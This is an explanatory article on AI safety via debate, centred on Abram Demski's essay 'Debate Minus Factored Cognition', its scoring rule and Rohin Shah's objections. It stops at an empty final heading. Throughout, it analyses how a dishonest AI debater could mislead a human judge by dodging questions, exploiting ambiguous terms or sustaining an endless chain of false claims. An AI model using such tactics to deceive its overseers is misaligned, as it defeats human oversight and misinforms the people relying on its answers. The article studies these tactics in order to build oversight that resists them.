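# Abram Demski's "Debate Minus Factored Cognition" and the case for AI safety via debate

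## What the case for debate assumed before December 2020

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system according to the verdict. The method works only if telling the truth is the best way to win. Researchers at OpenAI published the idea in 2018, and the usual case for it relied on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into subquestions small enough for a human to handle. In December 2020, Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to make the case without that hypothesis in his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

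### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to judge. A person can train a system by demonstrating a task or, when the task is too hard to demonstrate, by judging the system's attempts. For example, few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. Some answers are too hard even to judge, because a flaw may be too subtle for the judge to spot. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may not be real, and then someone has to point that out too. Debate extends this into a continuing exchange of criticisms and replies.

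In AI safety via debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though they may give the same answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater maximises its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

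Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of objections rather than listing everything relevant about the two places. A debater who abandons that line, as Alice would by switching to Hawaii, has admitted defeat and should lose.

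Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hoped, both debaters would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Much of the later argument is about equilibria because training, if it settles anywhere, should settle near one. A separate worry was that training might not settle. In one bad cycle they described, both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to catch lies because there are none left to catch, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

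### How a short debate can check a huge computation

The theoretical support for debate came from an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, factoring 4,294,967,297 by hand is slow, but checking that it equals 641 × 6,700,417 takes a minute. PSPACE, which computer scientists believe to be much larger, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

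The complexity argument replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Alone, H can answer only questions in P. If one system can offer a solution x for H to check, the pair can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, "there is an x that H accepts", where q is the question. These are the problems in NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, "there is an opening statement x that H accepts whatever the reply y". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE by a textbook theorem. Irving and colleagues concluded that for any problem in PSPACE there is some polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play yields the right answer.

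The two-sentence proof gives little sense of why this works. An argument tree explains it better. The tree starts with a claim and branches into the subclaims that support it, then their subclaims, and so on down to claims that the judge can check directly. In a scaled-down version of an example from the 2018 paper, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The debate requires her to split each disputed range in half and give a count for each half.

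```
1 to 16: seven primes                (false)
├── 1 to 8: four primes
└── 9 to 16: three primes            Bob disputes this
    ├── 9 to 12: one prime
    └── 13 to 16: two primes         Bob disputes this
        ├── 13 to 14: one prime
        └── 15 to 16: one prime      Bob disputes this
            ├── 15 is prime          Bob disputes this
            └── 16 is not prime
```

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. She was bound to lose once she gave a false total. Her counts for the two halves of the range must add up to her total, or the judge will notice, so at least one of them must be false, and Bob picks that one. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to attack.

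The judge in this debate accepts without checking that there are four primes from 1 to 8, because Bob had every reason to dispute the figure if it was wrong.

That reliance is safe under the theorem's strong assumptions. The judge has limited time but never errs. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false, and both play optimally. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as only analogies and gave several reasons why real judges might fall short: people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, they may lose track of a long exchange, and they often have to weigh evidence that can't be combined by a simple operation like addition. In their one reported experiment, which involved no people, two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as judge. With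 six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels. The gain is large, but the debaters could not misreport a pixel, and nobody had to follow an argument.

### Amplification, HCH and factored cognition

Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the same year in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In iterated amplification, a person, H, faces a question too hard to answer alone and can consult several copies of an AI system, X. H asks subquestions one at a time, reading each answer before asking the next, and then combines the answers. X learns to imitate H working with these copies, which makes X a slightly better helper for the next round. At first X produces noise and H does all the work. Later, someone comparing two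 designs for a city's transit system could ask X about usefulness, cost and risks, and get answers that already reflect many smaller questions about routes, maintenance and disruption.

If every round went perfectly and the rounds never stopped, X would approach an ideal that Christiano had named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build such a tree, but it served as a standard for a very good answer. Showing that debate approximates HCH would give some assurance about debate as well, and Demski gave this as one reason people habitually treated debate and factored cognition together.

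Irving and colleagues also had a formal reason to expect debate and amplification to have similar powers, at least in theory. One can define PSPACE through adversarial games of limited length or through recursion of limited depth. Debate matches the first definition and amplification the second. Debate was still being linked to amplification when Filan (2021) asked Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, to say what it was. She began her answer with the close relation between the two methods.

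Amplification depends on H being able to find helpful subquestions. Christiano and colleagues thought this likely, because organisations often outperform individuals and because the helpers need to improve the answer only a little for X to have something to learn from. They tested amplification on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and X learned almost as fast as a system trained directly on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program supplied the subquestions instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that the experiments did not show whether people can decompose real problems.

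Factored cognition is the assumption that questions can be answered by breaking them into subquestions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the writer of the Alignment Newsletter, distinguished two versions of it in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. On the strong version, a human can take any question and either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one. On the weak version, every question with a correct answer has some tree of subquestions in which the human can verify each answer at the bottom, and can verify each answer further up by assuming that the answers directly below it are correct. Shah added the condition that the human must never approve a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

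The two versions differ over who has to find the tree. A person who could never discover that 641 divides 4,294,967,297 can still confirm it, and the same may hold for the steps of a long argument. Amplification needs the strong version because it trains on a human's own choices of subquestion, and HCH needs it because its tree contains only humans. In a debate, the debaters find the tree. At each node above the bottom, an honest debater states the subquestions, their answers and the conclusion. At the bottom, the debater states the answer and the judge verifies it. The weak version is therefore enough if the debaters can find the whole tree.

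Irving and colleagues had already noticed this advantage in 2018, when they wrote that debate could work even if good subquestions were too hard for humans to produce. But debate requires less of the human only by requiring more of the AI, which the theorem assumes has unlimited computing power. Shah also allowed that the gap between the versions might close if the human had a large enough budget to search through possible trees.

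### What happened when people debated

OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team spent the second half of 2019 testing whether an actual person could do the judge's job. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the work in *Writeup*. Human experts stood in for the AI systems, one honestly defending the correct answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. They debated puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

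Free-form debates did not meet that standard, and they remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The honest debater was supposed to focus on the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument, but the dishonest debater steered the debate away from weak points by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or answering with new questions.

The team first tried to fix this with rules that made debates follow the tree. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, so the debate moves down the tree as in the prime-counting example, but with physics instead of arithmetic. The judge decides the debate based only on the last round.

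Physics turned out to be harder to debate than arithmetic because its terms are ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if the phrase means the ice and air together. Neither meaning supports both steps, so the debater could switch to whichever one supported the step under attack, and this is hard to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

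Barnes and colleagues addressed this problem with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the copy knows which claim the debate will move to. If the copies consistently give "the iceberg" one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step which that meaning makes false. If they contradict one another, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as pairs in which one partner leaves the room. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where even the solution to be checked may be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues were more guarded about its practical value, saying that it seemed to help.

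In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described several more fixes to the rules. One let a debater argue that an opponent's claims were misleading taken together, even if each was true. Another deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next, because a dishonest debater could otherwise keep returning to the same question. A third dealt with probabilities. If the honest estimate is 98% and a liar says 99.99%, a judge who rewards the better guess will side with the liar 98% of the time, so the new rules scored each estimate for accuracy instead. They also reported that none of these rules solved the problem of long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, the team invited outsiders to try to break the system and offered $30 an hour to people to train as honest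 debaters.

Under the 2019 rules, the judge was to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to accept any claim they agreed on. Barnes and colleagues recognized that this assumption might be false, but argued that if judging this way makes honesty win, then optimal play is honest, and it does not matter how the judge would rule between two liars. They acknowledged that they had not worked out how this instruction would affect training, when both debaters might well lie.

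### Demski's worry about the judge

Demski had not seen those rules in July 2020, when he asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) what a judge should do with claims that nobody has checked. He imagined a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and two debaters arguing over the sum of a long list, splitting it in half again and again as in the prime example. The obvious policy is for the judge to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. A judge who distrusts the debaters then ends up with many unverified subtotals and perhaps one verified sum of two numbers, which is almost no evidence about the total. A judge who trusts them does no better, because that judge expects the first debater, who chose an answer first, to have taken the true one, and so discounts the second debater's objections and never punishes a lie.

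Demski tried two other policies for the judge. If the judge counts every unrefuted statement as true, the last debater to speak has an advantage. If the judge rules against the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false, the debaters have no reason to split the sum, since each extra claim gives the opponent more to attack. Demski illustrated this second problem with a mock debate in which the first AI announces that the sum is 92, declines to support it, and wins.

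Christiano replied the next day that if N+1 steps of debate remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N steps. This rule resolves the problem in the mock debate, because a debater who gives reasons now beats one who gives none unless the other side challenges the reasons. It also makes trusting unchecked claims the judge's official policy rather than an awkward side effect, and the policy's reliability depends on the opponent's ability to challenge them. Christiano agreed that the assumption would not hold early in training, and called the question of what a judge may infer from it "basically the open research question". Demski was not fully persuaded, and in December he still described it as strange for a human judge to take claims about large computations as true until someone proves otherwise.

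Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, also answered the July post. She was sceptical of factored cognition and thought that debate could be useful without it. She suggested that an AI might give only answers that a person can fully understand and still be superhuman because it finds them so much faster. Demski replied that he had not thought of trying to separate debate from factored cognition.

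## Demski's argument and scoring rule

Five months after that exchange, on 29 December 2020, Demski published *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, his attempt to separate the two ideas. It drops one assumption that earlier arguments for debate had shared, rather than replying to the OpenAI team or to any one paper. The assumption was that every correct answer has a tree of subclaims that a person can check step by step. Demski assumed instead that every bad argument has a flaw that someone can explain to a person. He was unsure whether HCH was the right standard for a good answer and whether debate would approximate it, so he wanted a case for debate that depended on neither.

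### From bad worlds to bad arguments

The argument begins with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Human approval is such a measure. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the danger with "siren worlds", possible futures that look irresistible to anyone inspecting them but hide something terrible. A perfect computer model of a human judge would not remove the danger, because it would make the same mistakes as the human. The harder a system searches for the option that people rate highest, the more likely it is to find one that gets high ratings without being good.

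In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski had already criticised one proposed remedy, which was to have an AI optimise a weighted mixture of many guesses about human values instead of a single guess. He objected that a mixture of slightly wrong guesses is still slightly wrong, and that a powerful optimiser might sacrifice the correct guess entirely to satisfy enough of the others. Debate suggests a different remedy, in which people still judge the options but someone tells them what they have missed. That can work only if someone can put the hidden flaw into words.

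Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019) gave a reason to think that someone always could. A hellworld is a world of very low value by our own standards. Armstrong thought that a powerful AI could build one whose horrors were too complex to describe to us in full, but that a trustworthy AI could still summarise what was wrong with it. The AI could name the value that the world violated and explain how that value resulted from whatever procedure we use to work out our values. Human values come from humans, so Armstrong found it hard to see how anything could violate them in a way that nobody could summarise for us. Two months later, in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong said more bluntly that an indescribable hellworld cannot exist.

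Demski adopted this as the "No Indescribable Hellworld" hypothesis and used the term "defeater" for an explanation of why a proposal is bad. He did not think the hypothesis was clearly true or clearly false. He also noted that some versions of it might protect people only from sufficiently bad options, not mediocre ones.

Debate needs a stronger version of the hypothesis than Armstrong did. In Armstrong's thought experiment, the summary comes from an AI that people already trust, so they can believe it when it reports that a world violates some value they would hold after long reflection. A judge doesn't already trust a debater, so the debater must convince the judge on the merits. The explanation also has to be fairly short. A commenter on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. If they couldn't,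 their verdict at the end would be weak evidence of the values they had at the start.

Suppose the hypothesis is true anyway. People could then choose safely between proposals if they had a trustworthy source of defeaters, but training an AI to argue against proposals doesn't provide one. Goodhart's law applies to the objections as well as the proposals, because the AI would learn to produce whatever objections convince people, and a clever objection can turn people against a good proposal as easily as a bad one.

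Demski therefore assumed that "defeaters have defeaters". If an objection is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad, and the same holds for bad replies to the objection, bad replies to those replies, and so on. In the comments he added the condition that honest arguments never have honest defeaters, which he said he should have stated explicitly. Honest arguments may still have pseudo-defeaters, which are dishonest replies that convince the judge at first.

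Demski supported the assumption about arguments the same way as the one about worlds, by asking what it would mean for an argument to be indescribably bad. The question has less force for arguments. A violation of human values has some connection to human understanding because the values are ours. But an argument about whether a bridge will stand can be bad because of a fact about steel, and people may not be able to follow the explanation of that fact. The assumption may still be true, but it needs separate support.

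### The game and its scores

In Demski's game, the judge gives a verdict after every statement. One AI opens with a proposal, and the two sides take turns until the debate stops at random or neither has anything more to say. The judge evaluates each new statement as if nobody were going to defeat it. If it seems to defeat the previous statement decisively, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A speaker who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. Points accumulate over the debate, and there is no overall winner.

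In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. AI 1 suggests buying a kitten. AI 2 objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work every day until the money runs out, so that everyone there will like the person. The judge finds this convincing. AI 1 answers that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten if the person had to move, and that the health-conscious people at work would barely touch the doughnuts. The judge now sides with AI 1, and AI 2 concedes.

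| Event | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI 1 proposes the kitten | 0 | 0 |
| AI 2's objection convinces the judge | −2 | +1 |
| AI 1's answer convinces the judge | +1 | −2 |
| AI 2 concedes | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** |

AI 2 would have done better to concede straight away, which would have left both sides on 0. Demski wanted debaters to do this when their only available objection can be rebutted. But although AI 1 had a good answer to the objection and its proposal still stood at the end, it also finishes on −1, because a successful defence recovers only half the points lost to the attack.

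If both sides are honest and debates are likely enough to continue, neither gains by switching to dishonesty. Each debater can expect the opponent to concede an honest point and immediately refute a dishonest one. A debater who has already lied has no reason to keep lying, because the lost points are gone and the incentives for the next statement are the same as at the start. In a game with only one verdict, given at the end, a debater who has lied does better to keep defending the lie, even with a slim chance of winning.

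### Why losing must cost more than winning pays

Suppose a debater has run out of honest things to say and is deciding whether to concede, for 0 points, or to tell a convincing lie. The lie earns 1 point immediately. With probability $p$ the debate then stops and the liar has had the last word. Otherwise an honest opponent refutes the lie and the liar loses $L$ points. The lie is therefore worth

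$$1-(1-p)L.$$

If the penalty equals the reward ($L=1$), this comes to $p$, which is always positive. With a one-in-ten chance of stopping, the lie is worth +0.1 points on average, so the debater should tell it. With Demski's penalty of 2, it is worth −0.8, so the debater should concede.

A penalty of 1 would make the scoring zero-sum, since each convincing objection would move a point from one debater to the other. Moving more points at a time wouldn't help. If each objection moved ten points, the liar would gain ten, lose ten after a refutation, and keep the ten whenever the debate stopped before the refutation. Demski therefore gave up zero-sum scoring so that a liar would lose more points when a lie was refuted than the lie had gained.

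The penalty doesn't have to be 2. With $p=0.1$ and an opponent who always refutes the lie when the debate continues, any penalty above about 1.11 is enough to deter lying. A larger penalty helps against less reliable opponents, but if the opponent refutes the lie only half the time, even a penalty of 2 leaves the lie with an expected value of +0.1. Random stopping also has to be fairly rare. At a penalty of 2, lying has a positive expected value even against a perfect opponent if the debate is more likely to stop than to continue.

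### How much harder lying has to be

Real debaters will sometimes fail to refute a lie, and they may worry that a dishonest reply will defeat their own honest objection. Demski roughly estimated when objecting is still worthwhile. An objector gains 1 point if the objection works and loses 2 if the opponent then refutes it. If we ignore the small chance that the debate stops in between, objecting is worthwhile only when the objection is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest refutation of it.

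For example, if the honest objection works 80% of the time and the dishonest reply 30% of the time, objecting is worth 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = +0.2 points. If the dishonest reply instead works 50% of the time, objecting is worth −0.2 points, and the objector should leave the lie unchallenged.

By the same ratio, a debater can expect to gain from attacking a true statement with a lie only if the lie is more than twice as likely to succeed as the honest refutation that will follow. Demski concluded that the incentives somewhat favour honesty, and that they might favour it more if the judge can tell truth from lies with some reliability. When debaters seldom lie, an honest objector has little reason to fear a dishonest reply, so more lies meet with objections and lying becomes even less attractive. But if lies are hard to refute, few debaters will try, and lying will carry little risk.

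Nobody objects to anything when success rates fall in a middle range, either. If honest objections succeed 60% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, challenging a lie earns −0.2 points on average and challenging a truth earns −0.8, so the second debater should concede whatever the first one proposes. A false proposal then goes unchallenged even though the truth is easier to argue for. The first debater never earns points for an opening proposal, so the threat of an objection is the only reason to make a good one. Raising the penalty for failed objections would widen this range, because the penalty that deters liars also applies to honest critics who fail to persuade the judge.

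Demski called his calculation "sketchy math". Lies also vary in difficulty, so the calculation amounts to a general argument only if the easiest lie is twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. That condition is hard to meet across the broad range of questions people would want to ask an AI.

### Checking answers with a fallible judge

Irving and colleagues argued that debate could reach PSPACE, assuming a judge who never errs. Demski claimed only something like NP. Certain arguments cause his judge to fail, so the first answer may just be successful manipulation. The later rounds are meant to expose that manipulation, and they don't let the judge settle harder problems.

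Demski gave a deliberately absurd example in the comments. A person asks an AI for the shortest route through a set of cities. Checking the length of a proposed route is easy, but whenever the AI uses a word like "democratic" or "peaceful", the person approves the route without checking it. A second AI can point out this error, and Demski assumed that people correct such errors when someone explains them well enough. After the correction, the person checks the proposed route, which they could have done in the first place.

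The judge in this game evaluates each claim on its merits and does not assume that a debater could have justified it if challenged. This avoids the trust in unchecked claims that bothered Demski in July, but it means the judge can confirm much less. Such a judge can confirm that two numbers multiply to 4,294,967,297, but not a count of the primes up to a billion, because that would mean accepting subtotals that nobody has checked.

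Demski left open the possibility that debaters could also handle PSPACE problems if training reached the honest equilibrium, which would restore the connection to HCH. If NP wasn't enough, he suggested letting the judge start new debates on questions that would help settle the original one. Each generation of debaters would help the judge train the next, much as the helpers do in iterated amplification. Demski noted that this would need its own safety argument. It would also bring back some of the factored cognition he had removed, because the judge would have to think of helpful subquestions, which is the human's job in amplification. The argument without factored cognition covers the basic game, but the stronger versions may need the assumption again.

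### Kovarik's case for zero-sum scoring

Earlier in 2020, Vojtech Kovarik, another AI safety researcher, had similarly described debate as a way to protect people from hidden flaws in answers and arguments. Demski discovered the similarity only after he had started writing. But Kovarik had concluded that the scoring must be zero-sum.

In Kovarik's example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but may keep quiet if it means that both sides lose. Kovarik concluded that any departure from pure competition is likely to make debaters choose between exposing each other's flaws and protecting their shared total reward. Kovarik proposed testing any new rule by imagining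 the debaters as "greedy and super-smart humans" and looking for a conflict of interest.

Demski replied that the example is about an extra penalty for unclear debates, which his rules don't include. Under his rules, a critic who merely confuses the judge gets 0, the same as conceding. He accepted that the broader concern applies to his game outside the honest equilibrium. Every successful objection adds 1 point and removes 2, so the debaters' combined score is highest if neither objects.

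Demski compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. If a pseudo-defeater is always available, each debater can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, so both are down a point after each has done it once. Unlike players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the debaters take turns and can leave whenever they like. A debater who suspects the opponent of dishonesty should therefore leave as soon as possible, and the judge hears no objections. Kovarik's warning seems right about this case, and Demski's answer to it assumes training has already made the debaters honest. He later edited the essay to concede that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring.

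### Punishing lies directly

Demski saw another advantage in a game where neither side has to lie. If researchers could look inside a neural network and detect when it was working out how to persuade the judge instead of thinking about the question, they could penalise debaters for this in his game. In ordinary debate, as he understood it, the first debater gives the best answer and the second has to find a plausible lie, so punishing lies might stop training from making progress.

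This fits the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, in which one debater had to defend a clearly worse answer. It fits the 2018 proposal less well, because Irving and colleagues allowed both debaters to give the same answer and hoped both would be honest.

Demski described the advantage as fragile even in his own game. People would normally want at least two answers to choose from, but if the first debater had already given a very good answer, a rule requiring a second answer might force the other debater to lie. He therefore preferred to let the second debater concede immediately. The second debater would still have a reason to speak if the first answer was poor.

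### What the essay left unsolved

Demski acknowledged that honesty might not be the only equilibrium. If every argument, honest or not, has some pseudo-defeater, then a debater facing an unknown opponent can't tell whether honest or dishonest statements are safer. Honesty is still stable between two honest debaters, because each expects the other to concede to a sound point. But the scores don't guarantee that training will start near that equilibrium or move towards it.

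Early concessions make the problem worse. Honest debaters concede as soon as they can because they have nothing to object to, and debaters who expect dishonest attacks also concede early, to limit their losses. Someone watching a series of very short debates couldn't tell which was happening. The ability to refute dishonest objections keeps the other side honest, but short debates produce little training data about the later rounds, where debaters would learn it.

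Demski did not claim to have solved the training problem, but he thought step-by-step scoring might help. The value of a statement depends only on how the judge receives it and on the next reply, so training can be "myopic", rewarding a debater for immediate results and not for working towards a better position many turns later. He cited Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) as a related proposal that also suits myopic training. In it, one model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question, and another tries to say something that will move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. Demski added that the safety benefits of myopia were disputed.

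Myopic training would still need to find the honest strategy, and the essay gives no method guaranteed to find it. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "exploration guarantees" among the things that debate still needs. These are assurances that training will try enough strategies to find the good ones.

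## Rohin Shah's objections and what each side conceded

The longest discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* was between Demski and Shah, and both made concessions. Shah argued that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied weak factored cognition after all, and he saw no reason to abandon zero-sum scoring. They disagreed partly because they had different games in mind. Demski meant the 2018 version, where debaters write whatever they like and only the judge can enforce rules. Shah meant the version with OpenAI's later rules, which build a debate around objections to particular claims.

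### Whether defeaters bring back factored cognition

Weak factored cognition requires every correct answer to have a tree of subquestions that a person can check step by step. Shah tried to build such a tree out of defeaters. Applied to Demski's kitten example, his recipe gives this:

```
What should I do with the $100?  Buy a kitten.
├── Best defeater to that?  "You may have to move."          (on trust)
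├── Does it defeat the proposal?  Yes.
└── Does it fully defeat the proposal?  No.
    ├── Best defeater to that?  "Sally would take the kitten."  (on trust)
    ├── Does it defeat the objection?  Yes.
    └── Does it fully defeat the objection?  Yes.
        └── Best defeater to that?  None.                    (on trust)
```

A reply "defeats" a statement if it convinces the judge before anyone has answered it. It "fully defeats" the statement if it still convinces the judge once the debaters have run out of answers. Shah reasoned that if every dishonest argument has a defeater, and debaters can find it, then every question with a correct answer has a tree like this one. Some of the trees might be impractically deep, and he needed a further assumption to guarantee that they end.

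Demski objected to the answers marked "on trust". Weak factored cognition requires the person to verify every answer at the bottom of the tree, and nobody can verify that an objection is the best one possible without knowing how perfect debaters would play. Shah replied that these answers would in fact be true under optimal play. He wrote out a modified hypothesis in which the judge can accept one answer at each step without verifying it, the one that names the best defeater. Demski agreed that a person with access to a fully trained debate system could get such answers from it, but this doesn't help the judge during training, when no such system exists.

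They also meant different things by "dishonest". Demski meant manipulative: a dishonest argument looks valid on first reading but is bad. Keeping manipulative arguments away from a judge doesn't give the judge a checkable tree for every correct answer. If "dishonest" meant "lacking a valid tree", Demski's assumption would be far too strong, because a single reply would have to expose a flaw anywhere in the tree. In the prime-counting debate, Bob needed about thirty rounds to expose a false total for the first billion numbers, and on this reading he would have to do it in one. Demski compared that to assuming that PSPACE equals NP.

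Demski clarified the dispute by asking what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. Suppose the answer is fish, but no surviving evidence could establish it. A debater who says "fish" has no argument to offer, and under Demski's rules the opponent can earn a point by saying so. Since that objection is sound, it has no defeater. Facts about which debater conceded have no bearing on what Plato ate, so no tree made of such facts can lead to the right answer.

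Shah agreed that debate would not produce "fish". He defined the correct answer as the one people would want from the AI if they knew everything it knew. Here that would be "nobody can tell", or a guess based on the usual Greek diet. If the opponent claimed to know better, the honest debater could demand evidence, and the opponent would have none.

Demski thought that the word "correct" was hiding too much, and went through several things it could mean.

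| Meaning of "correct" | Do defeaters guarantee a tree for every correct answer? |
|---|---|
| True in fact | No. Plato's lunch is a counterexample. |
| What HCH would answer | No. HCH might solve PSPACE problems that Demski's judge cannot confirm. |
| Supported by an honest argument that can convince a person | Yes, but this covers only NP-like questions. |

Shah's argument works only with the last meaning, which leaves a much weaker version of factored cognition, restricted to questions whose answers already have arguments a person can verify. Shah looked back over the thread and found that he had been using something close to this meaning, treating an honest answer as one that debaters can justify with arguments that eventually have no defeaters. He still thought this was an interesting theoretical exercise but agreed that it didn't correspond to reality. Demski added a note for later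 readers, saying Shah had conceded that the defeater assumption doesn't seem to imply weak factored cognition. Shah said the summary seemed fine, though he was still a little confused about how factored cognition related to the thread.

Demski's assumption is separate from factored cognition, but it covers fewer questions. It concerns bad arguments and doesn't guarantee that a good answer has any convincing argument behind it. Demski said the crux for him was whether it is always possible to describe what is wrong with a bad argument. If it is, some form of debate might avoid manipulation even if factored cognition is false.

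Shah and Demski agreed more easily about the complexity results. Shah had suggested that a single round of debate could settle NP problems if the judge were allowed to answer "I don't know". He dropped the objection once Demski described the judge who approves travel routes because of a word like "peaceful". Demski had assumed that people took the PSPACE theorem as evidence about debate on messy real questions, but Shah doubted that anyone did. He thought the theorem gave a rough idea of how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, and he agreed that it provided little evidence about safety.

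### Shah's proof and the tree that never ends

Demski had given up zero-sum scoring because it encourages a losing debater to keep lying. If the judge gives one verdict at the end, a debater who has run out of honest arguments can keep producing pseudo-defeaters, and the lead may switch back and forth until one side happens to speak last. That would give the debater an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss. Shah replied that a liar who keeps fighting doesn't necessarily win, and he gave a proof for one case.

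Suppose the correct answer has a finite tree that the judge can check, the debate can go on as long as necessary, and the judge never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. The honest first player states the answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the subanswers, which the first player then defends in the same way. Each dispute takes the debate one level down the tree. Because the tree is finite, the debate eventually reaches a true statement that the judge can check directly. The honest first player therefore always wins, and no dishonest strategy can do better.

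If both players answer at the same time, the same honest strategy wins at least half the time. Neither player can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is an equilibrium there too.

The proof relies on weak factored cognition, which Demski was trying to do without. For debates with a fixed limit of N rounds, it needs the even stronger assumption that every correct answer has a tree at most N levels deep. Shah said this assumption was presumably false.

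Demski accepted the proof under a further condition, that the opponent really must dispute one of the first player's subanswers. The 2018 game has no such rule. He imagined a first player who argues that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The second player ignores all of this and argues that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the first player asks which step of the original argument is wrong, the second player professes not to know, since finding the mistake might mean searching an enormous tree, and asks the first player the same question in return. If the debate moves to the second player's argument, it can continue like this:

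```
2 + 2 = 5
└── because 2 + 3 = 6
    └── because 2 + 4 = 7
        └── because 2 + 5 = 8
            └── ...
```

Every line is wrong by one, but each would follow if the line below it were true. Any judge can add 2 and 3, but the sums stand in for claims that the judge can't check directly. The first player wants to lead the judge down to a claim the judge can check, but this tree continues forever without reaching one.

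The first player could ask the liar how deep the tree goes. An unlimited debate would eventually prove any number the liar gives false, but if the debate may stop at any time, the liar can name a number too large for the debate to reach, or avoid the question. Demski therefore thought the proof needed either rules that keep the debate on the first player's claims or an unlimited debate in which the judge treats repeated evasion as lying.

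Shah said he preferred the later OpenAI rules for this reason. Demski noticed that those rules let the malicious debater choose which disputed objection to pursue and so still keep the debate inside the endless tree. Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work, and Demski agreed that such a fix would not be hard.

Another commenter, who had worked on the OpenAI rules, pointed out that a never-ending tree wins only if no answer has a tree that reaches the bottom within the debate's limit. Cross-examination could remove the limit by having each debater commit to a whole tree in advance, so that the opponent can go straight to the weakest step or to a branch that never ends. These remedies work well when the honest debater has a finite tree to defend, but they help much less if, like Demski, one doesn't want to assume that such a tree exists.

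### How the penalty can protect a lie

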